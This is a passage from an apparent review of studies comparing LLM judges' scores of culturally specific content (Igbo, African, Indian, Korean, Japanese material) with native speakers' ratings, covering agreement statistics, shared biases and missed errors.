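The figures for suitability look contradictory, since the judge ranked the answers almost as the linguist did but rarely gave the same score. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the linguist gives 77 of 100 answers a 1 and the other 23 a 0, while the judge gives the same 77 answers a 2 and the same 23 a 0. Both sort the answers into the same two groups, so the rank correlation is 1. But they give the same score only 23 times, and their scores differ by 0.77 points on average. If their scores were paired at random, the average gap would be:

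(0.77 × 0.77 × 1) + (0.77 × 0.23 × 1) + (0.23 × 0.77 × 2) ≈ 1.12

If we calculate weighted kappa as for VOIR DIRE, but without squaring the gaps, we get 1 − 0.77/1.12 ≈ 0.3.

The averages in this example, 0.77 and 1.54, are close to the real ones, so the linguist probably gave most intelligible answers a 1 for suitability where the judge gave a 2. If so, changing the judge's 2s to 1s would bring its scores close to the linguist's.

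No such correction would work for accuracy, because the judge's ranking of the answers was also poor. Kappa is low partly because the linguist rarely gave any credit. The linguist's average score of 0.05 means that at least about 95% of the answers got a 0, and kappa tends to be low when scores are this lopsided. But the two scores were two points apart for about one answer in eight, mostly because the judge gave full marks to an answer the linguist considered wrong.

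The linguist's scores may have been too strict. The linguist had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and Uzor and colleagues had no second rater to check the scores against. Under the rubric, partly correct or superficial answers should get half marks for accuracy (a score of 1), but the published figures imply that only 3 of GPT-4o mini's 177 answers did. Another Igbo speaker might well have given more half marks, which would have narrowed the gap.

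The linguist gave every answer the same score for accuracy and depth, so the results on these measures also don't count as separate failures. Uzor and colleagues argue that detail built on a false premise has no real depth. That explains why inaccurate answers got a 0 for depth, but not why every fully accurate answer got full marks for it, since a short, correct answer could reasonably score lower on depth.

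### One rubric, five communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities scored 199 stories about everyday life with diabetes. Seven language models wrote the stories, and each story had four short paragraphs with pictures. Each person rated stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit. Five judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, used the same scale without a reference answer or examples of local ratings. The researchers ran each judge three times and averaged its scores.

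| | Raters | People's average | Correlation with people, across the five judges | Score bias, across the five judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

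The judges did very well on the Luo stories and much worse on the Kikuyu ones, although both were in English and set in Kenya. A judge's success on one community's stories is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on a neighbouring community's.

Disagreement among the raters lowers the correlation that any judge can reach, but it accounts for only part of the weak results. Ochieng and colleagues estimated the reliability of the averaged ratings at 0.77 for AmaXhosa and 0.66 for Xichangana, where 1 means no random disagreement. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of people like these raters would correlate with their scores at only about 0.88 and 0.81, the square roots of those reliabilities. The best real judges reached 0.40 for AmaXhosa and 0.51 for Xichangana.

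These correlations are uncertain because each community had only about 40 stories. For a correlation of 0.40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.63. Both AmaXhosa raters were women in their late twenties, so the judges might agree better with other AmaXhosa people.

The automated scores fail most clearly on the Xichangana stories. People gave nearly all of these stories low scores, which left little variation for a judge to track. That could explain a weak correlation, but not a bias of about 40 points. The raters complained that the stories' Portuguese sounded Brazilian and that some stories contained nothing recognisably local. All five judges nevertheless rated the stories as fairly well aligned with the community.

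Judges also supported their scores by quoting passages they marked as culturally relevant. They mostly chose the same passages on repeated runs (F1 of 0.78), while two people from the same community agreed with each other less (0.42). But the judges' choices matched people's poorly, with an F1 of only 0.22 even when partial overlaps counted as matches.

Some of this mismatch is harmless, because people marked short phrases such as "fried dough" while judges quoted longer stretches of text. The comparison also covers only passages that people considered true to their community, so it doesn't show how often judges miss mistakes. Still, it shows that a judge's consistency is poor evidence that it picks out what local readers notice.

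### When judges agree with one another

Judge models can agree and still be wrong, as when five judges made the same large error in the Xichangana scores. Yet researchers often use several judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of quality. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied this problem with data from PARIKSHA, a 2024 evaluation by Watts and colleagues of 30 models in ten Indian languages. They used 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight of the languages. Three people and five judge models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, had scored each answer. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of graders.

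| | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the automated judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. If judges and people had been scoring on the same basis, agreement between the two groups should have been about as high as agreement within each group. The judges must share some preference or blind spot that people don't have.

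Averaging scores from several automated judges won't remove an error they all share. Suppose every judge gives the score a person would give, plus a bonus for formal wording, plus or minus a random error. Averaging many judges' scores nearly cancels the random errors but leaves the whole bonus. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining judges moved scores towards what the judges had in common instead of towards people's scores.

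The "geometry" in the title is a way of picturing this. If we draw each grader's scores as an arrow, the angle between two arrows depends only on their correlation, r:

cos(angle) = |r|

If each set of scores is drawn as an arrow, perfectly correlated scores point along the same line (0°) and uncorrelated scores are at right angles (90°). For a fair comparison, the researchers set one person aside and compared both that person and each automated judge with the average of the other two people. On task quality, the judges were 60.7° from this average and the person was 56.4° from it. The difference was larger on linguistic acceptability (11.0°) and hallucinations (9.3°). For a single measure, the angle adds no information to the correlation, but drawing the scores as arrows makes it easier to see why averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove a deviation they share.

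The researchers compared both judges and people with the same target, a single person's scores. On task quality, the judges' average correlation with that target was 0.42, below the 0.47 between two people. The judges' average correlation with the average of all three people's scores was 0.52, and comparing that figure with 0.47 would have made the judges seem to outperform people.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that judges do better on task quality because it has a verifiable answer, and they classify the other two measures as subjective. "Subjective" is an odd label for hallucinations, since whether an answer invents a fact isn't a matter of taste. But a grader may need local knowledge to recognize an invented fact, as with many cultural questions.

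Language quality had the best agreement in the Igbo study, so its weak result here is surprising. The difference probably comes from the kind of answers being graded. In the Igbo study, about 30% of the answers that models wrote in Igbo were mostly broken output, including one that repeated the same word more than a hundred times. Any grader can tell such output from fluent prose, so the high kappa in that study is weak evidence that a judge can detect a slightly unnatural sentence.

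Training on human scores may not fix the problem either. In a separate set of health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, the researchers trained three judges on people's scores. Training spread out the judges' scores, which had been bunched together, about as widely as people's. But their average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, so the judges had learned little about which answers people preferred.

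### Ranking models instead of scoring answers

A judge that is unreliable on single answers may still identify the better of two models, because the ranking depends on average scores. Random errors largely cancel out over many answers, and a constant bias doesn't change the ranking because it adds the same amount to every model's average.

In the Igbo study, for example, the judge's total scores put the seven models in the same order as the linguist's, except that the top two were swapped. But the total consists mostly of points for language quality and suitability, which supplied 96% of the points that the linguist gave GPT-4o mini. On accuracy alone, the linguist gave the highest average to AfriqueQwen, a model trained for African languages, while the judge gave it to GPT-OSS 120B. The linguist's averages for accuracy were too low and too close together to rank the models reliably, so the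 experiment shows only that the judge could rank models by how well they wrote.

Rankings become unreliable when a judge's bias differs from one model to another. In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) had seven small models rewrite American maths problems for Indian readers. Five people from different parts of India scored 350 of the rewrites for cultural relevance, from 0 to 5. Two small judge models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, used a similar scale. The judge models saw the original and rewritten problems but no reference answer.

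| | People | Llama judge | Mistral judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.53 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.32 | 3.07 | 3.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.24 | 3.56 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.98 | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.93 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.75 | 2.71 | 3.21 |

Both judges scored every model higher than people did, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The Mistral judge gave all the models similar scores, including 3.21 for Llama-3.2-1B, which people scored at 0.75. Both judges ranked Mistral-7B first, but people ranked it fourth. The rank correlation with people's average scores is about 0.3 for the Llama judge and 0.5 for the Mistral judge.

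Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the judges reward superficial changes such as new names. In one of the original problems, Billy sells DVDs on a Tuesday. A model changed this to Rohan selling CDs on Diwali, a Hindu festival, without connecting the sale to the festival. The scoring guide awards just 2 points for changing only the names, so a judge that followed it should have given such swaps few points. However, the researchers compared only averages, and the judges' averages probably cover more problems than the human scorers read. Both judges are also far weaker than current models.

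Strong judges can get rankings wrong too. People gave the Kikuyu stories an average of 76 and the Xichangana stories 25. Adding Kimi's reported bias to those averages gives about 60 and 62, so a company relying on Kimi would conclude that its stories served both communities about equally well. Different people rated the two sets and may have used the scale differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

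According to Singh and colleagues, PARIKSHA also found that LLM judges agreed poorly with people on culturally nuanced answers. So even when a judge ranks models well, that is no reason to trust its verdict on an individual answer, for example when a company uses it to block unsuitable replies.

### Checking an answer against a written norm

Judges' scores have matched human scores more closely in studies that gave the judges a description of the relevant custom. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) had models give advice about everyday situations in 75 countries. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented norm is not to open gifts immediately, so a good answer advises the host to put the present aside.

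Two judge models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, labelled the model's advice as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the norm, given the country, the norm and the situation. Three people did the same task with the same information. Each person labelled 35 answers, including 20 that all three labelled, for a total of 105 labels on 65 different answers. Gemma's labels matched 85.7% of the human labels (kappa 0.72), and Qwen's matched 86.7% (kappa 0.73).

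Here the LLM judges were stricter than people, which shows that such judges are not always generous. When a judge called an answer aligned, people agreed 96% of the time, so most disagreements were about answers that people accepted and the judge did not. The two judges agreed with each other (kappa of 0.88) more than with people, as we would expect if they share some errors.

Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, graded explanations instead of advice. Ten models judged whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture and explained why. GPT-5 then graded the explanations on four measures:

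- Coverage is whether the explanation includes every essential part of the norm.
- Specificity is whether it reflects the norm of the particular subgroup, such as an ethnic or religious minority.
- Connotation is whether it correctly interprets a cultural symbol.
- Coherence is whether it logically connects the person, the situation and the norm.

Three trained annotators graded 400 of the explanations with the same rubrics. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the measure. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another on whether the model's basic verdict was correct (kappa 0.79 against 0.82).

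These are good results, but they may be somewhat optimistic. In 78 of the 400 cases (19.5%), GPT-5's scores differed greatly from the annotators' scores. Vo and Koyejo traced many of these cases to fine distinctions between subgroups and to long explanations that GPT-5 wrongly scored as logical. They then changed the grading procedure, and the correlation for coherence rose from 0.75 to 0.81. If they measured this on the same explanations they used to find the problem, the improvement might be smaller on new ones. They also don't report GPT-5's average scores next to the annotators', so we don't know whether it scores higher or lower than people overall.

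The three annotators had access to the same kind of reference material as the judge, GPT-5. The data cover up to 145 countries, so the annotators couldn't know all of those cultures from experience. The study therefore shows that GPT-5 and the annotators interpret written norms similarly, but not whether GPT-5 agrees with members of those cultures.

### When a reference translation is not enough

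A reference answer helps less if the grader measures only general similarity to it. For VakyArth, Singh and colleagues had models translate remarks from four Indian languages into English. They scored the translations with COMET, a small trained network that compares a translation with the original and a human translation. One native speaker of each language also scored the translations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and whether they kept the implied meaning.

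Singh and colleagues chose this version of COMET because it correlated better with people's scores than two competing metrics did. They still concluded that automatic metrics can miss when a fluent translation loses the speaker's meaning, especially for implicature and for words such as "this" and "that".

For example, a speaker in one Tamil item compares two pumpkins, saying that "this one" looks less ripe and "that one" looks better. A translation that calls both "the pumpkin" is grammatical and repeats most of the right words, but the listener can't tell which one to buy.

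If most bad translations are bad in obvious ways, a metric can correlate well with human scores overall and still miss the few whose only fault is a lost implication. With one rater per language, we also can't tell how consistently native speakers would score those cases.

### Does a reference answer explain the difference?

The five studies that compared LLM judges directly with new human ratings differ in whether the judge had a reference. The table shows their designs and main results.

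| | Material graded | Judge | People | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Uzor and colleagues | 1,238 answers about Igbo culture | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | Not reported | Kappa 0.11 for accuracy, 0.83 for language |
| Ochieng and colleagues | 199 illustrated stories | Five models, including GPT-5.5 | 19 | No | Correlation 0.26 to 0.89 |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Rewritten maths problems | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 5 | No | Scores 0.5 to 2.5 points too high |
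| Vo and Koyejo | 400 explanations | GPT-5 | 3 | For most measures | Correlation 0.72 to 0.81 |
| Arif and colleagues | 65 pieces of advice | Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.6-27B | 3 | Yes | Kappa 0.72 and 0.73 |

The pattern suggests that automated scores match human scores more closely when the grader has a reference answer. GPT-4's 94% agreement with the researchers on TaarofBench also supports this, because there it only had to compare each reply with the expected behaviour.

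But a judge can track human scores closely without a reference. The judges of the Luo stories had none, yet their scores correlated with human scores at 0.82 to 0.89, higher than any correlation in CURE. The stories came from both strong and weak models, so some differences in quality may have been easy to see. The judges may also have been more accurate about Luo life than about the other communities.

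In CURE, the prompt for grading connotation appears to have given GPT-5 only the symbol's name, without the norm it received for coverage and specificity. Yet connotation had the highest correlation with human scores, along with coherence after the correction. The annotators also agreed with each other most on connotation, so it may have been the easiest of the four measures to grade.

Automated scores can disagree with human scores even when the model has a reference. In CCBENCH, GPT-5.2 had a written checklist but often disagreed with the human annotators. A checklist leaves room for interpretation if an answer can respect a norm without mentioning it.

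The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a reference. The studies with references used stronger judges than the Igbo study and DIWALI did, and shorter, simpler material than the illustrated stories. In *The Culture Within*, the human graders also saw the norm, which probably made their scores more consistent and so easier to match. A proper test would have one judge grade the same answers with and without the norm, and compare both sets of scores with those of local people who hadn't seen it.

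It is essential to withhold the norm from the human annotators, because they and the judge can agree on a wrong verdict if they all rely on the same norm. Arif and colleagues took their norms from profiles of whole countries and acknowledge that customs vary within each country, as INDICA showed for India. If some Indonesian families open presents right away, a judge and three annotators who have read the documented norm may all reject advice that would suit those families.

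## Which cultural errors do automated graders miss?

In the studies where LLM judges agreed most closely with people, the judges usually had a written norm to check. But a text can feel wrong to local readers without breaking any written norm. A story set in Bangladesh may put its hero in a coffee shop where readers there would expect a roadside tea stall. A story set in Indonesia may present jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although it reminds Indonesian readers of funerals. Both examples come from *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether LLM judges notice such errors unaided. The judges missed more than half of the errors native speakers marked, and they were worst at noticing missing context.

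### From winks to thick errors

The idea behind the benchmark comes from anthropology. In *Thick Description*, Geertz borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in which two boys each contract an eyelid. One has a twitch, and the other is winking to signal to a friend. The two movements would look identical on film. A thin description reports only the movement, while a thick description includes what it means to the people involved.

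Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, applied this distinction to AI-generated pictures. They asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to write prompts about their own cultures, comment on the pictures, and then discuss them in workshops. Some complaints were about facts, such as the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower. Others were about meaning. One Pakistani participant said that women at a press club, where women go to protest, looked as if they had come for a picnic. Another objected that every man in the pictures had a beard. Many Pakistani men have beards, but showing only bearded men repeats a foreign stereotype.

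Some participants who couldn't explain an objection said only that "there's a vibe". Qadri and colleagues take this as a sign that some cultural knowledge won't fit into a rubric. That is plausible, although participants explained many other objections clearly enough to be written down. The workshops also showed how little one person may know about a whole country. A participant from Skardu, in northern Pakistan, described egg-breaking contests at the festival of Nauroz, while another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi.

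Qadri and colleagues sorted the complaints into five kinds, which JuICE adapts to text:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | A checkable fact is false | An Indonesian university offers a degree that it doesn't have |
| Incoherence | Real elements don't belong together | Capcay, a vegetable dish with a wet sauce, fills a pizza cone meant for eating on the move |
| Specificity | The text draws a custom too broadly or too narrowly | An answer treats Indonesian students' "religious activities" as the same thing as Islamic study |
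| Connotation | The symbolic or emotional meaning is wrong | The scent of jasmine is "a harbinger of peace" |
| Missingness | The text leaves out context that it needs | A fan in a Seoul sports bar grips a soda during a big match, when beer is the norm |

JuICE counts inaccuracy as thin and the other four as thick. It also divides language errors into thin and thick. Using the wrong word for soy milk is a thin error, while printing the English slogan "Nailed It!" on a product for Korean students is a thick one, because the phrase may not encourage them as intended.

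The line between thin and thick is less clear than the table suggests. Another example of missingness is a list of Indonesia's religions that omits Catholicism and Confucianism, an omission anyone could find by checking the list against the six religions the government recognises. A Gemini model assigned most of the categories. On a sample, its agreement with people was moderate (kappa 0.56) and only slightly lower than people's agreement with one another (0.59).

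### How people and models marked the errors

JuICE contains 1,050 answers about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, written by three language models. The answers are stories, creative ideas or practical advice, and run up to about 400 words. All the answers about the United States are in English. For each of the other three countries, half are in English and half are in the country's main language. Another model first corrected the grammar so that simple slips wouldn't dominate the errors.

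Two native speakers first independently marked every passage in an answer that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. Each speaker then checked the passages the other had marked, and both checked those the models had marked. An error entered the answer key only if both speakers accepted it. After the researchers merged duplicates, 7,470 errors remained, about seven per answer.

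To test a judge, the researchers compared the passages it marked with those in the key. Two people rarely mark exactly the same words, so they measured overlap:

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage

Suppose the key marks the nine words "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". A judge that marks only "a harbinger of peace" shares four of the nine, an overlap of 0.44, while one that marks only "jasmine" has an overlap of 0.11. The researchers counted a match when the overlap was above 0.2, so only the first judge gets credit. They chose this threshold because it best reproduced another model's verdicts on whether two marks, with their explanations, concerned the same problem. The agreement wasn't perfect (an average F1 of 0.79), so a judge sometimes gets credit for marking the right words for the wrong reason.

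### What the judges found

The researchers tested ten judges in the main experiment. This table shows the five with the highest F1 and the one with the lowest.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
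| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Even the best judge missed almost half of the errors, and more than half of the errors it marked were not in the key. Recall also varied by type of error. The next table gives the range across the six judges with the highest F1.

| Kind of error | Recall |
|---|---:|
| Plain language mistakes | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy | 0.38 to 0.69 |
| Connotation | 0.25 to 0.55 |
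| Specificity | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| Missingness | 0.19 to 0.31 |

Recall for missingness may be low partly because of the scoring. An omission has no exact place in the text, so a judge could notice the same omission as the annotators but mark a different phrase. In a second test, judges only had to say whether a given sentence contained an error, and recall for missingness was still just 0.10 to 0.31. Differences in where marked phrases begin and end therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a judge could still have marked a neighbouring sentence instead.

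Across a wider set of 14 judges, F1 was lowest for American answers (0.21) and highest for Bangladeshi answers in Bengali (0.42). This is weak evidence that judges understand Bangladesh better than the United States, because most of the errors people found in the Bengali answers were language mistakes, which are easier to detect, while about 70% of those in the American answers were thick. Four models built for Korean or Southeast Asian languages did no better than the strongest general ones.

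### How a judge can be 85% accurate and miss most errors

In the sentence test, Claude Opus 4.7 had an accuracy of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.24. Both figures can be true because most sentences contain no error. Its published scores imply that about 18% of the sentences did, which gives roughly these counts per thousand:

| | Judge reports an error | Judge reports no error | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
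| Sentence contains an error | 44 | 139 | 183 |
| Sentence contains no error | 13 | 804 | 817 |

The judge was right about 848 of the 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 85%, but it found only 44 of the 183 errors, a recall of 24%. A program that never reported an error would be right about 817 sentences, so the judge's accuracy was only three points higher. Its precision was high (0.77), so an editor who checked the few errors it reported would seldom waste time. But a lack of reported errors would be very weak evidence that a text had none.

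### Would a native speaker have done better?

JuICE has no native-speaker baseline, so we don't know what F1 a careful local reader would get, and it may not be high. In the first stage, annotators marked an average of 2.26 passages per answer, while the finished key has about 7.1 errors per answer. A single annotator therefore found at most about a third of those errors on average. Gemini 3 Pro marked 4.85 passages per answer and GPT-5.1 marked 3.26.

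A large share of the key must therefore have started as a model's suggestion. Agreement with the models' marks averaged 84% to 93%, depending on the country and language, but agreement between the two speakers averaged only 64% to 87%. Perhaps the models pointed out clear errors that people had overlooked. A confident explanation may also have persuaded annotators to accept an error that wouldn't have bothered them as ordinary readers.

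Because models helped to build the key, it favours errors that models can find. The researchers checked for this by repeating the test with only the errors that people had found. The highest recall fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so even the judge that found the most missed 52% of the errors that native speakers had noticed themselves. The highest F1 fell to 0.26, but this figure is less informative because it exaggerates the decline. A judge could lose precision by marking a real error that a model had found and two people had confirmed, since those errors were no longer in the key.

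People also noticed a different mix of errors. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT found. The gap between people and Gemini is modest, and since Gemini marked more than twice as many passages, it may well have found more thick errors in total. The results are good evidence that automated judges and local readers overlook different things, but they don't suggest that local readers catch everything.

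An error counted only if both annotators agreed on it, which may make the judges' precision look lower than it is. In the American answers, annotators rejected about 36% of each other's marks. Some of those marks may have been mistakes, but others probably described errors that many Americans would notice. If a judge marked one of these errors, it would count as a false alarm only because these two annotators disagreed about it.

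The 44 annotators also don't represent the populations of the four countries. The researchers recruited them mainly through universities and Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Of the ten Korean annotators, eight were under 25 and nine were women, while 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men. Older people might well object to different details, especially in stories about families, funerals or work.

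### Why checking facts and norms is not enough

Researchers have tried to make grading of cultural content depend less on a judge's taste, for example by matching answers against listed norms. For *CultureBank* (2024), researchers collected about 23,000 descriptions of customs from TikTok and Reddit and generated questions from some of them. GPT-4 then judged whether a model's answer contained the custom behind the question. Human experts also compared answers in that study, but they struggled to say which was more culturally aware, partly because they didn't belong to the groups concerned.

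JuICE applied this method to 210 of its answers. The 98 that passed still contained an average of 6.08 errors each, compared with 8.63 for those that failed. These figures include language errors, which the method was never meant to detect, but one answer that passed shows why matching norms isn't enough. It responded to a question about Korean desserts, based on the documented custom of eating sweet garlic bread, by claiming that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The judge accepted this as consistent with the custom, but Korean annotators rejected it because they knew of no such desserts.

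A grader that matches answers to a norm checks for one piece of knowledge and ignores the rest of the answer, so it can pass an invented detail that resembles the norm. JuICE classifies the black garlic as incoherence, a thick error. It could equally be an inaccuracy, since someone could check whether bakeries sell such products by visiting enough of them. The example is therefore better evidence against matching norms than against checking facts.

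Fact-checking fails for other reasons. Following a method from Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *CaLMQA*, the JuICE researchers had a model extract cultural claims from each sentence and look for evidence. From "She hurried downstairs where her mother had made paratha and lentil soup", it would extract the claims that both foods are common breakfasts in Bangladesh and that houses there often have several storeys. The results were poor:

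| Source of evidence | Unsupported claims (of 15,134) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 11,052 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Google Search | 2,958 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The Wikipedia version rejected nearly three-quarters of the claims, mostly because the selected articles didn't cover them. Encyclopedia articles are unlikely to mention everyday facts, such as that Bangladeshi houses have stairs. The search version found support for many more claims, but in 2,122 sentences it supported a claim in a passage that annotators had marked as wrong. The check misses errors in how an answer uses a true fact. For example, one answer correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief but used the word for mourning at a funeral, whereas Koreans understand *han* as a much broader and more historical feeling.

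### Errors that models know enough to avoid

Missing knowledge doesn't explain all such errors. In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 places in India read stories that six models had written, each set in the reader's home region. They marked 2,925 errors, and 88% of the 540 stories had at least one. In one story, the menu for a wedding feast included pakhala, an Odia dish of fermented rice that hosts don't usually serve at weddings.

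Bhagat and colleagues then turned the errors into questions, such as where in Manipur a certain statue stands. The six models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes. In Indian languages, they answered 60% correctly. Some of the questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, so guessing raised the scores a little. Still, the models could often state a fact when asked but failed to use it when writing a story. Similarly, a model acting as a judge may be able to explain what jasmine means in Java but overlook the word when grading a story.

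TALES also shows a drawback of counting errors, which is that a model can avoid them by being vague. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story (3.5), but its stories had the least cultural detail, with about 46 references to things such as food, clothing and customs. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 3.9 errors per story with about 87 such references, and readers found its stories more relatable (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3). Human readers can penalise vagueness as missing context, but automated judges detect that category worst, so an automated error count will probably reward bland answers.

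Judges do much better when they are directed to the important detail. In Vo and Koyejo's study, the instructions named the symbol to check, and GPT-5 agreed well with people about connotation. A judge in JuICE has to identify the jasmine as important without being told. The two studies used different measures, so the size of the gap between them has no clear meaning, but noticing a problem is plainly harder than assessing one already pointed out.

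### Telling judges what to look for

To try to help judges, JuICE added definitions of the error categories and examples of marked paragraphs to the prompt. It tested this mainly on Gemma-4-31B, averaging four runs with different prompts.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain instructions | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| With examples of thin errors only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
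| With definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| With definitions and examples of all kinds | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

F1 rose by only 0.01, less than the typical variation between runs (about 0.02). The more important change was that recall rose while precision fell. For every thousand errors in the key, the figures imply that the judge found about 45 more and made about 125 more marks that matched no error in the key. This may be worthwhile if a local editor reviews the marks, especially as some of the extra marks may be real errors, but it would not be if a company blocked every answer that the judge criticised.

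Giving judges definitions and examples of all kinds of errors raised recall by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones, although incoherence was the only individual category with a statistically significant gain. Giving examples of only thin errors lowered recall in four of the five thick categories. This suggests that judges use the examples to decide which errors count, so a narrow selection can make them overlook others.

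Guidance had a similar effect on stronger judges. Recall for thick cultural errors rose by about 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 for Gemini 3 Flash, but precision fell by about 4 points for each, and F1 fell slightly. These models had only one run per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. The gains in recall are consistent with judges having some relevant knowledge that they don't use unless prompted. But they still missed many thick errors, and a definition of connotation doesn't supply specific cultural knowledge, such as what jasmine means in Indonesia.

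### Noticing awkward Japanese but not how cold it seems

A judge can also notice that something is wrong with a text but misjudge how people would feel about it. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026), 1,536 native speakers each read one Japanese email and rated its writer. Learners of Japanese wrote half of the emails, and the other half were native speakers' rewrites with the same content. The emails asked for a recommendation letter or more time, or declined a request.

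Raters used a five-point scale to judge fluency, status (whether the writer seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and solidarity (whether the writer seemed approachable, trustworthy and considerate). They scored the learners' emails 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status and 0.49 lower on solidarity. So imperfect Japanese made writers seem less capable and less warm, even though they were saying the same things.

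Six LLM judges, also given no information about the writers, penalised the learners on all three measures. GPT-5.4's penalty was close to people's on fluency (0.95) and slightly larger on status (0.62), but every judge understated the loss of solidarity. PLaMo Prime 2.1, a Japanese model, came closest with a gap of 0.38, while GPT-5.4's gap was only about 0.2.

The models used a narrower range of scores than people did, which would shrink all their gaps. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalised solidarity significantly less than status, while people penalised the two about equally. Orita and colleagues suggest that automated judges can infer fluency and apparent competence from the wording, whereas warmth depends more on whether readers see the writer as an outsider. They note that people's ratings didn't differ significantly between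 learners with different first languages, while the models' ratings usually did. This evidence is weaker than it looks because individual people's ratings vary widely, which can hide small differences, and each model rated every email only once with randomness switched off.

Whether a judge should copy the human penalty depends on its job. A judge helping a learner revise an email to a professor should warn that the email may seem cold, and these judges would understate that risk. In screening job applicants, a judge that copied native speakers' reactions would be copying a prejudice. An employer might not notice the prejudice from the judge's explanations, because the models mentioned competence in at most 11% of them, even when they had scored the learner lower on competence.

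## How much does a score depend on the judge, the language and the grading instructions?

A score can change substantially when researchers reword the grading instructions, switch judges or translate the text, even if the content stays the same. This is a particular problem for tests of implied meaning, because the instructions can give the model the meaning of an ambiguous phrase.

### "We will consider it"

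When a Japanese company tells an investor "we will consider it", it may be expressing a real intention or politely declining. Peng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Ebisu*, collected such answers and had two finance experts rate how far each company had committed itself, from −2 (strong refusal) to +2 (strong commitment). Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, then had four models rate the 253 answers in the published dataset, using five different rubrics. Three of the rubrics treat the phrase differently:

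- The literal rubric counts it as +1, because the words express an intention to consider.
- The balanced rubric tells the model to weigh the words against Japanese business custom and decide whether the phrase is a real qualification or a polite deflection.
- The pragmatic rubric says that it is typically a polite deflection, or −1.

The table compares each model's labels under the literal and pragmatic rubrics, and gives its accuracy under the balanced one.

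| | Same label under literal and pragmatic rubrics (%) | Answers that moved from +1 to 0 | Accuracy under balanced rubric (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 58 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.6 | 22 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.5 | 33 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4 | 23 | 54.2 |

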